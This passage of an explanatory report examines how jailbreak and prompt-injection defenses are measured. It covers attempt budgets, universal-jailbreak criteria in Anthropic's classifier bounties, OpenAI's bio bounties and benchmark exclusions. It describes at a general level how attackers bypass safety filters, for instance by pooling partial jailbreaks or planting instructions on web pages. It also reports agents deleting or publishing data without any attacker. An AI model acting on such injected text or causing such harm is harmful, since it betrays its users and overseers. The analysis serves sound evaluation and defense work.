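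Suppose a defense stops the harmless email every time but does nothing about the malicious program. The average would fall noticeably, but the user's worst risk would stay the same. Publishing the highest rate for any one goal next to the average would reveal this. The highest rate is less stable than the average because it may be partly luck when there are few trials per goal, so testers need more trials before relying on it.

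### When a small budget is fair

A test with few attempts is fair if something stops real attackers from making more. A company that runs a chatbot can watch for repeated jailbreak attempts and close the account making them. Anthropic, for example, monitors its coding product for malicious use and acts against the accounts involved.

The effect of such bans can be estimated. Let p be the probability that an attempt succeeds and q the probability that a failed attempt gets the account banned. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

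p / (p + q − pq).

If p is 1% and q is 10%, an attacker's chance of success is 9%, compared with near certainty for an attacker who is never banned. Using ten accounts would raise the chance to 62%. A developer who cites bans to justify allowing only a small number of attempts therefore needs evidence on how quickly bans happen and how hard it is to open a new account. Bans offer no protection for a model that anyone can download and run.

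They also do little against prompt injection, because the account belongs to the victim. An attacker who emails malicious instructions to a company's agent can usually send another email the next day, and a failed attempt may go unnoticed. The 15 attempts in the Gray Swan test would take about two weeks at one email a day. NIST also considers repeated attempts the more realistic test when an attacker can easily make them.

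An attacker can also reach many victims with a single text. Anthropic warns that instructions planted in a public web page could compromise any agent that reads it. In OpenAI's internal test of Astra, attacks worked 0.21% of the time on average. At that rate, a page read by 10,000 agents would hijack about 21 of them. This expected number is the number of agents times the rate per attempt, even if the attempts are not independent. The rate per attempt is therefore the right measure for an attacker who doesn't care which agents are hijacked, but a low rate is reassuring only if few agents will see the text.

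An attempt budget should also count practice attempts, such as those made on the attacker's own copy of the product. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, the single GCG response came after 500 steps of revising the prompt, so "one attempt" described only the final submission.

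## Counting only jailbreaks that work on many questions

Someone who wants a chatbot's help to build a chemical or biological weapon needs answers to many questions. Some developers therefore test whether anyone can find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets harmful answers to all or nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. In such a test, a jailbreak that works on half the questions counts as a failed attack, although scoring each answer separately would record several successes.

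### Why many answers might matter more than one

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain why Anthropic uses this criterion. They worry mainly about people without scientific training who could do an expert's work with an AI system's help. The argument has four premises:

- Building such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs help with nearly all of them.
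- A novice can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so the answers have to be reliable.
- The answers have to be detailed and specific, because general knowledge isn't enough.
- Only a universal jailbreak provides all this, because a partial one leaves steps missing.

If all four are true, a developer can tolerate a few leaked answers as long as nobody finds a universal jailbreak.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the effect of many steps with a simple model. The attacker must complete every step, and the steps are independent. A fully detailed answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step, and an answer with half the detail gives 50%. Going by their most successful tester, they assume that an attacker gets full detail from the guarded system 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise. The average chance per step is then

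0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77,

compared with 0.95 for a system without safeguards. Raising both numbers to the power of the number of steps gives this table.

| Steps that need the AI's help | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% | 1.2-fold |
| 10 | 60% | 7% | 8-fold |
| 50 | 8% | 0.0002% | 36,000-fold |

For 50 steps, Sharma and colleagues report a median reduction of about 100,000-fold, probably because a few lucky attackers raise the average. They stress that the model is only an illustration. A real novice could, for example, ask again after a mistake, which would make the safeguards less effective than the table suggests.

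The table supports the argument for novices, but an attacker who lacks only one step is in the top row, where the safeguards barely help. Such attackers are a concern. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, who can presumably manage many steps themselves. In cybersecurity, an attacker may need only one answer. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks allows a higher rating for one sufficiently severe output, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak works on little else.

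The premise about reliability has better support. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. A novice who relied on such answers for many steps would probably get some steps wrong. But the gap between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

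The premise about detail is plausible, but the model's 95% and 50% figures are assumed rather than measured. It is easier to check whether attackers can combine partial jailbreaks, because Anthropic's tests provide some evidence.

### The bounty and its ten questions

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check user messages and model answers. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues ran a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding faults. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated over two months. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), so the "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's abstract is a cautious figure.

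Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model scored each answer using a checklist, and an answer passed if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions they got answered, and could usually resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

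Sharma and colleagues received 113 reports and excluded 28: 17 that reviewers marked as not applicable, nine on the wrong subject and two that resubmissions had replaced. None of the remaining 85 got answers to all ten questions, though nine got answers to more than six. When answers had to be fully detailed, the best report got five, and the most successful participant got six across all their reports.

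These figures combine each participant's reports but do not pool reports across participants. At half detail, at least four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest, so the participants as a group answered all ten questions. Attackers who shared their methods could fill many of the gaps that each partial jailbreak leaves.

Some of the ten passing answers may not have been useful. Sharma and colleagues found that many high-scoring answers were long, general texts that matched the checklist without explaining how to do the harmful task. A real attacker would also have no checklist for judging which partial answers to trust. Combining jailbreaks is therefore possible, but harder than one would expect from the count.

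One report seemed to contain answers to all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues traced this to a software error that let some text through after the filter had flagged it, and they did not count the report as a universal jailbreak. They disclose the case in a footnote. Excluding it is fair for a claim about the filter, but the system as a whole did fail, since an attacker could have exploited the same error.

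The prototype also blocked about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chat site, far too much for a public product.

### The automated test

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons only and tested it on artificially generated jailbreak prompts. The success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them, according to Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The page gives the denominator as 10,000 prompts, but the paper reports the result for the 5,681 attacks held out from training, so the 4.4% represents either about 440 successes or about 250.

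This test counts prompts, whereas the bounty counted reports that answered every question. Sharma and colleagues had also removed prompts that failed even on a model without safeguards, which helps explain the high starting rate of 86%. On a random sample of prompts from the bounty, the ordinary model without classifiers had an attack success rate of about 14%, and the prototype classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The drop from 86% to 4.4% is therefore weak evidence of how often people's own attempts would succeed.

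Sharma and colleagues report that no single type of attack in the test got answers to all ten questions. Hundreds of successful prompts aimed at those questions could still give an attacker a lot of information.

The practical version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was small partly because this version covered a narrower subject. An improved version that covered the bounty's full range of weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic. Neither rate was measured on the prototype that withstood the bounty, so quoting "no universal jailbreak" next to "0.38%" combines results from two different systems.

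### The public demonstration

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one level at a time. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort. The company's chart shows 339 people passing the first level, so the participant count seems to leave out anyone who didn't pass it.

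Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case. The other two got answers to all eight questions, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. An attacker who only wants the answers would count all four as successes, but one who wants a reusable method would count only one or two.

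In January Anthropic could report that no participant had found a universal jailbreak, but after the demonstration it could no longer say this of the technique in general. The two results are compatible, however. Even if the systems and questions had been identical, zero successes among 183 participants would have been consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to 1.6% of participants, well above the demonstration's rate of one in 339, or 0.3%.

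Anthropic points out that the demonstration gave attackers two advantages. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, and the company left the filters unchanged all week instead of responding to successful attacks. Both points are reasonable, though real attackers could also take longer than a week.

A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* described the earlier testing as a bug bounty "in which one universal jailbreak was found". This merges the two tests, since the original bounty produced no universal jailbreaks and the demonstration produced one.

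### Three summaries of one invented test

Suppose 100 people each try one method on ten forbidden questions. Ninety-six get no answers, and the other four get these:

| Participant | Questions answered | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 4 |
| C | 2, 5, 8 | 3 |
| D | 1, 9 | 2 |
| All 100 together | 1 to 9 | 9 |

The developer could honestly publish any of these summaries:

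- No participant found a universal jailbreak.
- The most successful participant answered six of the ten questions.
- Together, the participants answered nine of the ten questions.

The statement about universal jailbreaks would also be true if no attacker had gotten an answer to any question, so it doesn't show how close the attackers came. An attacker could get answers to six questions with the best single method, and a group could get answers to nine by sharing methods.

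The statement also depends entirely on question 10. If the model doesn't know the answer to that question, nobody can win, however weak the safeguards are. If the answer is in any textbook, an attacker with the other nine answers can look it up and have all ten. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered, which makes both problems less likely.

### The 2026 successor

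Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, compared four versions of the classifiers in new bounties with eight questions. The last-generation system follows the 2025 design. The exchange system reads each answer together with the question. The two-stage system sends only suspicious conversations to a second filter, which uses more compute than the first. The production system does the same, but its first stage reads the model's internal activity.

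The main measure is the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities" per thousand queries. A jailbreak counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
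| Exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

Bounty participants thus found universal jailbreaks for the last-generation and exchange systems, and experts outside the bounty found some for the two-stage system.

Counting jailbreaks that get answers to six or seven questions improves on the all-or-nothing rule because it records near misses. It also exposes an inconsistency in how "universal" is used. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak in a footnote as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions, whereas Sharma and colleagues had written "the vast majority". The one high-risk vulnerability in the production system would seem to meet the looser definition, since it got answers to at least six of the eight questions. The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak for that system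 relies on a stricter rule, which requires answers to all eight.

The rate per thousand queries adjusts for different amounts of testing, but it halves if testers send twice as many queries to find the same jailbreaks. For the last two systems, Anthropic stopped deducting participants' credits for queries, which may have encouraged them to send more. It also replaced four of the eight questions and lowered the rewards for jailbreaks that answered fewer questions, so participants had less reason to report one that answered six. But participants received the old questions and checklists to practice with, which should have made them more effective.

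The counts are also small. At the last-generation rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities. If discoveries were independent, testing at that rate would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. The production system may well be the strongest of the four, but one discovery in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing is not firm evidence that it is.

During a month of trial use on real traffic, the production system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. In the same paper's table, the last-generation system refused 0.073%, so the drop from that system was about a third. The table also shows lower refusal rates for the exchange and two-stage systems than for the production system.

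### Later bounties and the wording of results

OpenAI has used the same criterion. Its bounty for ChatGPT agent offered $25,000 for one prompt that got all ten questions answered from a new chat, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) kept both prizes. The smaller prize covers attackers who combine partial jailbreaks and gives them a reason to report their success.

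OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the set to five questions and listed no prize for combining prompts, although OpenAI could still reward partial successes. A complete success is easier with five questions than with ten equally hard ones, so a bounty that nobody wins is stronger evidence for the defense when it uses five.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) turned this into a permanent private program and raised the top reward to $50,000. Participants sign a nondisclosure agreement, so outsiders may depend on OpenAI to learn how many partial jailbreaks participants find.

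System cards and company statements describe such results differently. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes a refusal rate for single jailbreaks. For Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, Anthropic's system card describes breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". In a separate statement that month, Anthropic wrote that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, which it defined as a method that unblocks "a wide range of cyber capabilities". That definition doesn't specify a set of questions, so readers can't tell how many a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. Anthropic added that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks and that someone will probably find a universal one eventually.

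Outside researchers can report many successes without contradicting a statement that no jailbreak worked on many questions. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), for instance, tests 7,826 harmful requests and counts a single answered request as a success.

Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. Critical is the highest of five levels on the company's draft scale, which combines four factors: how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The rating can also go up if a jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with others. If the system card uses this scale, its claim accounts for combined jailbreaks and single severe answers, which the universal criterion misses. But the claim would still be true if testers had found a jailbreak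 rated high, one level below critical.

Governments may not accept the universal criterion either. Soon after Fable 5's release, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. The US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company withdrew both models for everyone. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a possible narrow, non-universal jailbreak.

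## Telling a fair exclusion from an inflated claim

Anthropic and the US government seem to have disagreed about whether a narrow jailbreak counts, so running more attacks would not have settled their dispute over Claude Fable 5. To judge an exclusion, a reader has to know why and when the testers made it, and what they then claimed.

### The argument for exclusions

A fair test of a defense should reflect the purpose it was built for. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing image classifiers, treats the threat model as part of the defense. An attacker who can change a classifier's weights will defeat it regardless of any filter in front of it, so a test that allows such changes doesn't show how well the filter works. The purpose can also limit what counts as harm. The developer of a malware detector may care only about malicious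 programs that pass as harmless, not about harmless ones flagged as malicious.

No test can cover every attack. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. There are also far too many possible jailbreaks to test them all. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a 2026 study by the research organization FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues assembled 67 jailbreak techniques that combine into more than 100 million attacks, and ran 1,500 of them.

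The third premise is that a narrow claim can be checked. One counterexample would refute "No change of ℓ2 size up to 1.5 fools this classifier", whereas "This defense is secure" is either impossible to refute or trivially false, depending on how the reader interprets it. Carlini and colleagues also hold attackers to the claim's terms, so someone who fools the classifier with a different kind of change has learned something useful but has not broken the defense.

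All three premises are true, but none justifies a particular exclusion. A developer can describe a defense's purpose after seeing where it failed, and many developers claim general protection. For such claims, Carlini and colleagues recommend broader tests, such as rotating the images, and warn against training the defense on those tests.

Testers can't try every attack, but that doesn't settle which ones they should leave out, and the choice can greatly change the result. Timm and colleagues counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the forbidden requests in at least one of five subject areas. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations of techniques were universal (6%), compared with 385 of 500 combinations that an experienced tester put together from the same techniques (77%). A study that used only the random combinations would have reported a correct figure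 but made the model look much safer.

Neither set contained a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But finding none in 1,000 random combinations is still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true share as high as 0.3%, or about 300,000 universal jailbreaks in a pool of 100 million.

Readers can check a narrow claim only if its terms are public. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) examined 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its faults. Of these, 23 did not define harm, 18 left the definition to the model that scored the replies, and only five developed their own.

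Testers can also have good reasons for secrecy. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from an industry consortium, withholds its attacks so that criminals cannot copy them and developers cannot train against them. Approved auditors can inspect the evidence, but other readers have to trust the testers or the auditors.

### The argument against exclusions

Attackers don't have to use the route that the developer tested, and they can switch to another model if one refuses their request. Timm and colleagues put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that costs varied more than a hundredfold between models.

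Suppose attacks by one route succeed 30% of the time and attacks by another succeed 20% of the time. A defense cuts the first rate to 1% and leaves the second unchanged. A report that excludes the second route would show a thirtyfold reduction, but an attacker who always takes the better route would go from 30% to 20%, a reduction of a third. Excluding the second route is much easier to justify if it is difficult or impossible to use. For example, few people can alter the internal numbers of a model that runs on its developer's own computers, so testers can reasonably leave out attacks that require this.

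Some harm involves no attacker. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) re-created security incidents with agents running on five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in none of the 138 sessions with untrusted instructions, such as prompt injections, but in 26% of the sessions without an attacker. All five models did worse without an attacker. Because the sessions re-create known incidents, the 26% doesn't estimate how often agents cause harm in everyday use. But the results show that an agent can score perfectly on prompt injection tests and still delete or publish things it shouldn't.

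The other premise is that readers remember the headline and forget the limit, and citations provide some evidence for this. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested defenses against an attacker who did not know about them, solely to show that some failed even then. They now regret not making that purpose explicit and discourage others from citing the paper to support assuming such an attacker. Similarly, a later paper cited the WASP benchmark's intermediate success rates simply as attack success rates. But these cases support putting the limit in the headline, where it is harder to leave out, rather than testing everything.

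### Six questions to ask

Both arguments leave room for a narrow test with an equally narrow claim. Six questions help to identify one:

1. Did the testers fix the exclusion before they saw the results?
2. Does the reason for it hold apart from the defense's weakness?
3. Does the headline carry the limit?
4. Do the testers give both the raw and the adjusted counts?
5. Did they apply the same rule to the undefended system?
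6. Can an attacker switch cheaply to the excluded route, and if so, does another safeguard cover it?

Published guidance supports three of these fairly directly: fixing choices early, fitting the claim to the limits of the test, and treating the undefended system the same way. Existing guidance also calls for reasons, records and a list of safeguards. The other three questions, about independent reasons, paired counts and what is lost by switching, go further and are a synthesis that draws on cases such as FIDES.

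### When and why the testers made the exclusion

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) define data snooping as relying on information that would not be available in practice. One form is cleaning up a dataset after looking at all of it. They found snooping, at least in part, in 73% of 30 papers from leading security conferences. They also warn researchers not to remove test cases whose correct label is uncertain. The equivalent in a jailbreak test would be dropping replies on which judges disagree, although a real system will produce such replies too.

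Making choices after seeing the results can mislead even honest researchers. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) studied language models that check code for security flaws. The researchers tried several ways of presenting evidence to the models and picked the most promising one, but its benefit did not replicate on new data. They then registered their later hypotheses before testing them. A developer who tries several exclusions and keeps the one with the lowest attack success rate runs the same risk.

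Testers may look at results before setting up a test if those results come from separate cases. Maple and colleagues chose the settings for each attack on about 15 practice requests that they left out of the benchmark. They also picked the 264 requests for the main test by how 12 models had answered them without a jailbreak. They kept only requests that at least two models had answered unsafely, and preferred those that most models had handled safely. Because of this filter, the benchmark's rates don't apply to harmful requests in general. But the testers applied it before the jailbreak test, and every model faced the same requests.

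Maple and colleagues write that a benchmark meant for purchasing, release or regulatory decisions must state why each attack and each kind of harm is in or out. A reader can then ask whether the reason would still apply if the defense had done well. Two exclusions in their own benchmark have reasons that don't depend on how the models performed. They left out specialized advice, such as medical and legal questions, because their rules allow a full answer there as long as the model adds a disclaimer, which an attacker would ignore. They also lost two of the ten models they had selected because the hosting company changed its catalog.

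"Our filter cannot read encoded text, so we left out encoded attacks" is a different kind of reason. The exclusion may be a sensible limit on what the filter is for, but it also reflects a weakness, and the developer should present it as one. Carlini and colleagues offer a more exact test for exclusions based on secrecy. A developer may assume that attackers lack a piece of information only if the developer can easily replace it after a leak and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system.

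Excluding an attack for an independent reason can still favor some systems over others. Timm and colleagues left out dynamic attacks, which revise themselves against the live model, because running them across so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. That reason applies equally to every model, but they note that dynamic attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. The exclusion therefore probably helps the models at the top of the leaderboard most.

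### What the published result includes

In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute asks developers to first state what their safeguards must achieve, and preferably which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming. Any exclusion is then part of the requirement before there are results to defend. Developers next list the safeguards, gather evidence with help from outside parties, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether all this is enough. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template.

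Chouldechova and colleagues similarly recommend that anyone comparing attack success rates define exactly what each rate estimates, and check that the estimated quantities are comparable and support the conclusion. The rates are not comparable if one defense was tested on all attacks and the other only on unauthorized actions, however carefully each developer worked.

Timm and colleagues mostly claim no more than their test supports. They write that failing their minimal standard shows that a model lacks safeguards other companies already use, but that passing it does not guarantee the model is secure. They repeat this warning in their summary, next to the good results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But the name *AI Security Leaderboard* is broader than the test, and people will quote a model's rank without the warning.

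Giving raw and adjusted counts lets readers undo an exclusion. Even when testers have no result for the excluded cases, their number is enough to calculate a worst case. Let R be the success rate on the cases that remain and e the excluded share of all cases. The rate over all cases must then lie between

(1 − e) × R and (1 − e) × R + e.

Maple and colleagues prepared twelve attacks but left one out of the analysis because their automated judge could not assess it properly. With the other eleven, models gave unsafe answers 18.65% of the time. If each attack had the same number of cases, the rate for all twelve would be between 17.1%, if the excluded attack always failed, and 25.4%, if it always succeeded. Both figures are higher than the 11.08% rate for the same requests without a jailbreak, so the exclusion does not change the conclusion that jailbreaks make unsafe answers more common.

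Near-zero results are much more sensitive to exclusions. If a developer reports a 1% attack success rate after leaving out a fifth of the cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%.

Maple and colleagues made a similar calculation about a mistake of their own. One of the tested models had also helped write the prompts for one attack, which may have made the model look weaker than it was. They kept the attack, disclosed the overlap, and calculated that removing the attack could not change the model's grade.

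Such corrections depend on complete and detailed records. *MechAudit-40* (2026), which tests 40 kinds of attack, keeps refusals, inapplicable cases and crashes in its data instead of rerunning those attempts until something works. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because existing logs were not detailed enough to recalculate the published rates.

An attack may fail for reasons unrelated to the defense, so Carlini and colleagues advise testers to also attack a copy of the system with the defense removed. If the attack fails there too, something else is stopping it. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) reports on a defended agent for which 28 of 53 types of risk had no successful attacks. The paper points out that seven of those 28 had none without the defense either. Excluding the seven lowers the share of risk types with no successful attacks from 53% to 46% (21 of 46). Some types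 had only five cases, and zero successes in five cases is compatible with a true attack success rate as high as 45%.

### Where attackers can go instead

An exclusion is easier to accept if a different safeguard covers the missing attacks. Under the AI Security Institute's plan, developers list the safeguards that stop harmful behavior, those that keep attackers from getting access, and those that maintain the protection over time. A reader can check whether any of these covers the excluded attacks and whether it was tested. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* for realistic threat models and for judging whole systems instead of single models.

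The second safeguard has to address the harm the first one leaves out. In *EvoSafeHarness*, some attacks that still succeeded used actions the agent was allowed to take, such as emailing the person the user had named, and the harm was in what the email said. Another rule about permitted actions would not stop such an attack, but a person who reads the email before it goes out might.

### Verdicts on six common exclusions

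Whether an exclusion is fair depends on what the paper claims, so each row of this table gives a claim that the exclusion allows and one that it does not.

| Exclusion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Image changes beyond a distance limit | Fair for a claim about small changes, inflated for a claim about security in general | The limit is exact and testers set it in advance, but many real attackers can ignore it at no cost |
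| Text-only attacks on FIDES | Fair for a claim about actions and leaks, inflated for a claim about all attacks | Both counts are public and the rule also covers the undefended agent, but users get only an untested warning label against misleading text |
| Attacks that adapt to the defense (static attack sets) | Fair for a minimum check, inflated as evidence that the defense withstands attackers | Adapting is often cheap, and the usual reason for leaving it out is the testers' convenience |
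| Conversations longer than one message | Fair for comparing replies to a single message, inflated for a claim about a chatbot | Every model faces the same limit, but a user can send a second message for free |
| Infeasible cases | Fair if testers drop the same cases with and without the defense and give their number, otherwise inflated | An attack that could never work shows nothing about the defense, but dropping cases from one side only spoils the comparison |
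| Jailbreaks that are not universal | Fair for dangers that require many answers, inflated for dangers that require one | The reason is independent of the results, but attackers can combine partial jailbreaks |

A static test is more useful when testers follow it with an adaptive one. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) takes its main results from attacks that the researchers built before they finished the defense. They then ran the same attacking program, with the same budget, against the finished version. The defense lowered the attack success rate from 43.3% to 8.3% for attacks on privacy and data flow, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% for the category it handled worst. A developer can use these results to decide what to fix.

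The MLCommons benchmark is a good example of a fair single-message test. Its summary states this limit before the results, and the paper lists what else it leaves out, including images, agents and attacks on training. The results still need careful reading, because three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers with a jailbreak than without one. Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that the models refused because they recognized the style of a jailbreak, or that they did not understand the altered request. They recommend reading such scores alongside a measure of the model's capability.

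For universal jailbreaks, the threshold and the judge can combine to set a higher bar than the definition suggests. The automated judge in Timm and colleagues' study missed 23.6% of the real successes in a sample that people had also labeled, and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures. At those error rates, a jailbreak that truly worked on 90% of requests would have an expected score of

0.764 × 0.9 + 0.023 × 0.1 = 69%,

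which is below the 75% threshold. To reach 75%, it would have to work on about 98% of requests. The judge may do better on the clear, detailed answers that a strong jailbreak produces, so the real bar is probably lower than that. But the finding of no universal jailbreaks for two models could still conceal some that work on most requests, and publishing the highest score for each model would show how close the attackers came.

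### Two objections

Critics can't object to an exclusion they don't know about, so readers who ask the six questions might end up trusting a paper that doesn't mention its exclusions more than one that discloses them.

In their review of the 30 security papers, Arp and colleagues recorded a pitfall as absent if the authors had narrowed their claims to allow for it, and judged authors more mildly if they acknowledged it. They marked a pitfall "unclear from text" if the paper lacked the information to rule it out. Authors discussed only 22% of the pitfalls the reviewers found. Readers can likewise treat an unanswered question as unanswered, not as a pass. Disclosure also helps the author, because readers who know that a tenth of the cases are missing can calculate the worst case instead of having to allow for an error of unknown size.

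A limit disclosed in an appendix does little to correct a broad claim in the abstract. Good answers to all six questions also don't show that a defense works. Carlini and colleagues say that some useless defenses would probably satisfy every item on their own, much longer checklist, and that some of the strongest defenses known at the time did not.

The other objection, that attack papers choose favorable cases too, is correct, as the comparison between the best of 392 responses and a single response showed. When Maple and colleagues built their benchmark, they could not reproduce some of the success rates in the original papers. The reasons they give are that the original papers used looser definitions of success and older, weaker models, and that attacks tuned to one model worked less well on others. According to *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, by Xin, Chen and colleagues,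 earlier jailbreak studies attacked the models without the filters that usually surround them in a product. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that a high score is also not evidence of actual harm.

The six questions therefore apply to attack papers as well. A reader should ask whether the researchers chose the target models before or after seeing which ones were vulnerable, and whether they state in the headline that the filters were off. But if a developer claims that no attack of a certain kind works, one valid counterexample refutes the claim, no matter how many failures the attacker left out. An attacker who claims a 90% success rate has to count the failures too, because the rate depends on them.

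### A model statement

The following example result covers all six questions. The figures with the defense in place come from the invented log of 1,000 attack cases, and the other details are also invented.

In 800 attack cases that called for an unauthorized action, the action took effect in 10 (1.25%) with the defense and 240 (30%) without it. The defense's permission check stopped another 30 attempts. The defense restricts what the agent does, not what it says, so it does not cover text-only attacks, and the test plan separated the two groups before the first run. Text-only attacks succeeded in 80 of 200 further cases with the defense and 84 without it. Over all 1,000 cases, the success rate fell from 32.4% to 9.0%. Attackers knew the design, could practice on their own copy with up to 500 queries per goal, and had one scored attempt per case. The agent completed 70% of ordinary tasks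 with the defense and 74% without it. The tests did not cover repeated scored attempts or instructions planted in tool descriptions. Users see a warning on answers based on outside text, but nobody has tested whether they heed it.
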